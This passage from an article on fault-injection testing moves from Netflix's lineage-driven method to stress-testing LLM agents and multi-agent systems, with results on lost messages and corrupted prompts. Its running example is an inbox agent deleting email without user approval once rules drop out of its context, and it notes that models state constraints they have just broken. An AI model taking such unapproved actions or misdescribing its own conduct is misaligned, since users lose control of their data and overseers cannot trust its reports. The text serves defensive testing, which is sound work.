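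The case study was App Boot, the request that loads the Netflix application and a member's first list of videos. From the initial call graph, it looked as if a crash in one cache could break the request. When the team injected that crash, other services rebuilt the list and the request succeeded. The software added this new path to its model and then tested the cache only in combination with a fault in the services that replace it.

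After just under 200 experiments, the software had no more combinations to test. It had found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from streaming, and several of them required more than one fault.

Alvaro and colleagues compare the 200 experiments with the roughly 2¹⁰⁰ needed for an exhaustive search, which nobody would attempt. App Boot involves about 100 services, according to Alvaro and Andrus's conference slides, *Monkeys in Lab Coats*. Crashing each service alone would take 100 experiments, and crashing every pair would take 4,950. The study does not report how many of the 11 failures random or expert-chosen tests would have found with the same effort. The failures that needed several faults are the strongest evidence for the method, because single-fault tests would have missed them.

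The team used reports from customers' devices as its oracle because it could not rely on the services' status codes. Some requests returned "200 OK" and still showed the customer an error. Some injected faults also disabled the device reports, so the team counted a missing report as a failure until somebody had investigated it. An agent tester should treat a missing action log the same way.

### Applying the method to an agent

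For an inbox agent, the good outcome might be that it deletes nothing before the user approves. Three things could each support that outcome: the rule in the context, a task description that uses the word "suggest", and an approval gate on the delete tool. A fault combination has to defeat all of them:

$$\text{rule lost} \land \text{"suggest" lost} \land \text{gate fails open}$$

This narrows the search considerably. A compaction that drops both pieces of text, followed by a timeout at the gate, is well worth testing, but a dropped rule combined with a slow calendar lookup probably isn't. Random selection would give both combinations the same priority.

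The outcome is an absence, though, and its lineage is harder to trace because a run records what caused an event but seldom why something didn't happen. Molly has the same problem when a step depends on a missing message, and one of its solutions is to consider every event that could have affected whether the message arrived. A scaffold can make tracing easier by logging events that stand in for the absence, such as each refusal by the gate and each request for approval.

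A larger difficulty is that no log shows which sentence in the context the model relied on. The scaffold can log which files, messages and tool replies entered the context, just as Netflix logged which services answered a request. Asking the model which sentence it used is unreliable, since Zhu and Yuan found that models could usually state a constraint they had just broken. The tester has to run the agent many times with and without a given sentence and compare the rates of forbidden effects.

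Removing one sentence at a time can give the wrong answer. If the rule and the word "suggest" are each enough to stop the agent, removing only one changes nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing all single sentences and pairs in a 20-sentence summary requires 210 versions, or 12,600 runs at 60 runs each. A tester should therefore begin with the sentences that state rules, permissions or the task.

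Randomness also weakens the guarantee. Molly can rule out a fault combination after one successful run because its method assumes that the same program with the same faults will produce the same outcome. An agent's outcome can vary between runs, so one clean run rules out very little. Repeating 200 experiments 60 times each would take 12,000 runs, and even if every run succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on each experiment's failure rate would still be about 5%.

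Netflix dealt with random variation by applying each experiment to several requests and recording a bug only if more than 75% of them failed. This is sensible when unrelated errors are common, but it would pass an agent that deletes email without approval in half of its runs.

Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, propose a more drastic way to reduce the search. They conjecture that injecting only delays at the boundaries between components would address most bugs in fault-tolerance code, because unit tests can handle explicit errors and corrupted replies. This may be right for ordinary services, but it is very unlikely to work for agents, because a unit test can't establish how a model will interpret a fragment of a reply.

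### The stage and place of a fault in systems of several agents

A fault's position can matter more than its type. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into messages between agents that shared a task. They tested 100 tasks, three models and three ways of arranging the agents:

- **Sequential:** a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision agent pass messages along a single path.
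- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor gives the work to a worker, then checks the result and makes the decision.
- **Flat:** the sequential path, plus a direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the decision agent.

The table gives the success rates of DeepSeek V4 Flash on administrative web tasks when one message never arrived. It includes only tasks that the system had completed without a fault:

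| Arrangement | Request to the worker lost | Tool result lost | Evidence from the worker lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

All three arrangements would appear to tolerate lost messages well if a tester dropped only requests, but two of them would appear not to tolerate lost messages at all if the tester dropped only the worker's evidence.

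The traces show a reason for the difference that is consistent with the lineage method. The worker receives tool results inside a loop, so it can often get the same information again. Among 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost a tool result, 82 received the data in a later message, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. Once the worker hands over its evidence, the loop has ended, and evidence lost at that point can reach its destination only by a second path.

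The flat arrangement's advantage comes partly from the experiment's design, because the direct link carries a copy of the evidence from before the fault. In a follow-up test where the fault reached every path, the flat arrangement failed in all 18 runs. The scoring may also exaggerate how badly the other two arrangements failed, since it can mark a run with a correct final answer as a failure if the expected evidence didn't arrive.

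Results from one kind of task didn't carry over to another. On tasks from Reddit, software engineering and a simulated company, every run failed when the request or the tool result was lost. The most harmful type of fault also differed between kinds of task. In the flat arrangement, corrupted evidence caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but 3.1% of software engineering runs, while partial evidence caused failure in 53% of shopping runs and 100% of software engineering runs.

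*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects faults in a wider range of places. It uses 15 fault types, introduced by changing an agent's prompt, rewriting its output during the run, or rerouting messages between agents. Systems in which agents review and revise each other's work neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

Jia and colleagues also found that more advanced models were better at reasoning about content but more vulnerable to corrupted prompts, because they followed instructions more strictly. A campaign that only rewrites outputs could make a stronger model look safer than it is. Both studies measured whether the system completed its task, so they are evidence of where faults have an effect, but only indirect evidence of where faults cause forbidden actions.

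### What a coverage report should state

A single coverage percentage would hide most of these differences, and it would depend on how finely the tester divides the faults. Zhou and colleagues group the faults that a receiving agent can observe into seven families, while *MAS-FIRE* has 15 types and AgentChaos has 65 configurations.

A tester can avoid this problem by publishing the list of what the campaign covered and what it left out. The following entries are an invented example for an inbox agent whose trace has 40 injection points:

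| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Injection points | 12 of 40: both compactions, five approval checks and five mailbox replies. No faults in the first request |
| Fault types | 4 of 6: delay, lost reply, truncation and removed sentence. No duplicated messages or false values |
| Combinations | Single faults only |
| Rules tested | "No deletion before approval". The rule against archiving was not tested |
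| Unsafe actions available | The delete tool worked in every run, before and after the fault. No tool for forwarding mail |
| Repetitions | 48 faults, each with 20 recorded histories run three times, for 2,880 runs |
| Faults that took effect | 2,700 reached the agent, and 2,300 changed what it read or when it read it |

The entry on injection points should include the stage, because "12 of 40" could mean twelve file reads that no rule depends on. The entry on combinations matters even if the campaign tested none, because readers should be able to see that most pairs remain untested. AgentChaos, for example, has only eight compound scenarios. The entry on unsafe actions has to cover what the agent could do after the fault, because an agent cannot commit a violation without a tool that executes it.

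The number of histories should be reported with the number of runs because repeated runs from the same history are not independent. Zhou and colleagues account for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate confidence intervals. In the invented campaign, 60 runs of one fault without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 4.9% if the runs were independent, and 14% if all three runs from each history always had the same outcome.

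Testers often don't report whether the fault took effect, although this can change the result substantially. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faulty runs in their main experiment and excluded the 318 that ended before the fault could occur.

A fault can also reach an agent and change nothing that matters. In one *MAS-FIRE* example, the injected contradiction is a 10% discount on orders over $100, where the discount must not exceed $5. Many programmers would read the $5 limit as a cap and write a reasonable function. An agent that does the same sees no contradiction, so it has not recovered from a fault.

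The tester should report the number of effective runs for each fault as well as the total. If the 2,300 effective runs contained no forbidden effects, the pooled bound would be 0.13%. But if the truncated approval reply took effect in only 31 of its 60 runs, the agent could still delete email without approval in up to 9% of cases after that fault, even assuming the 31 runs were independent.
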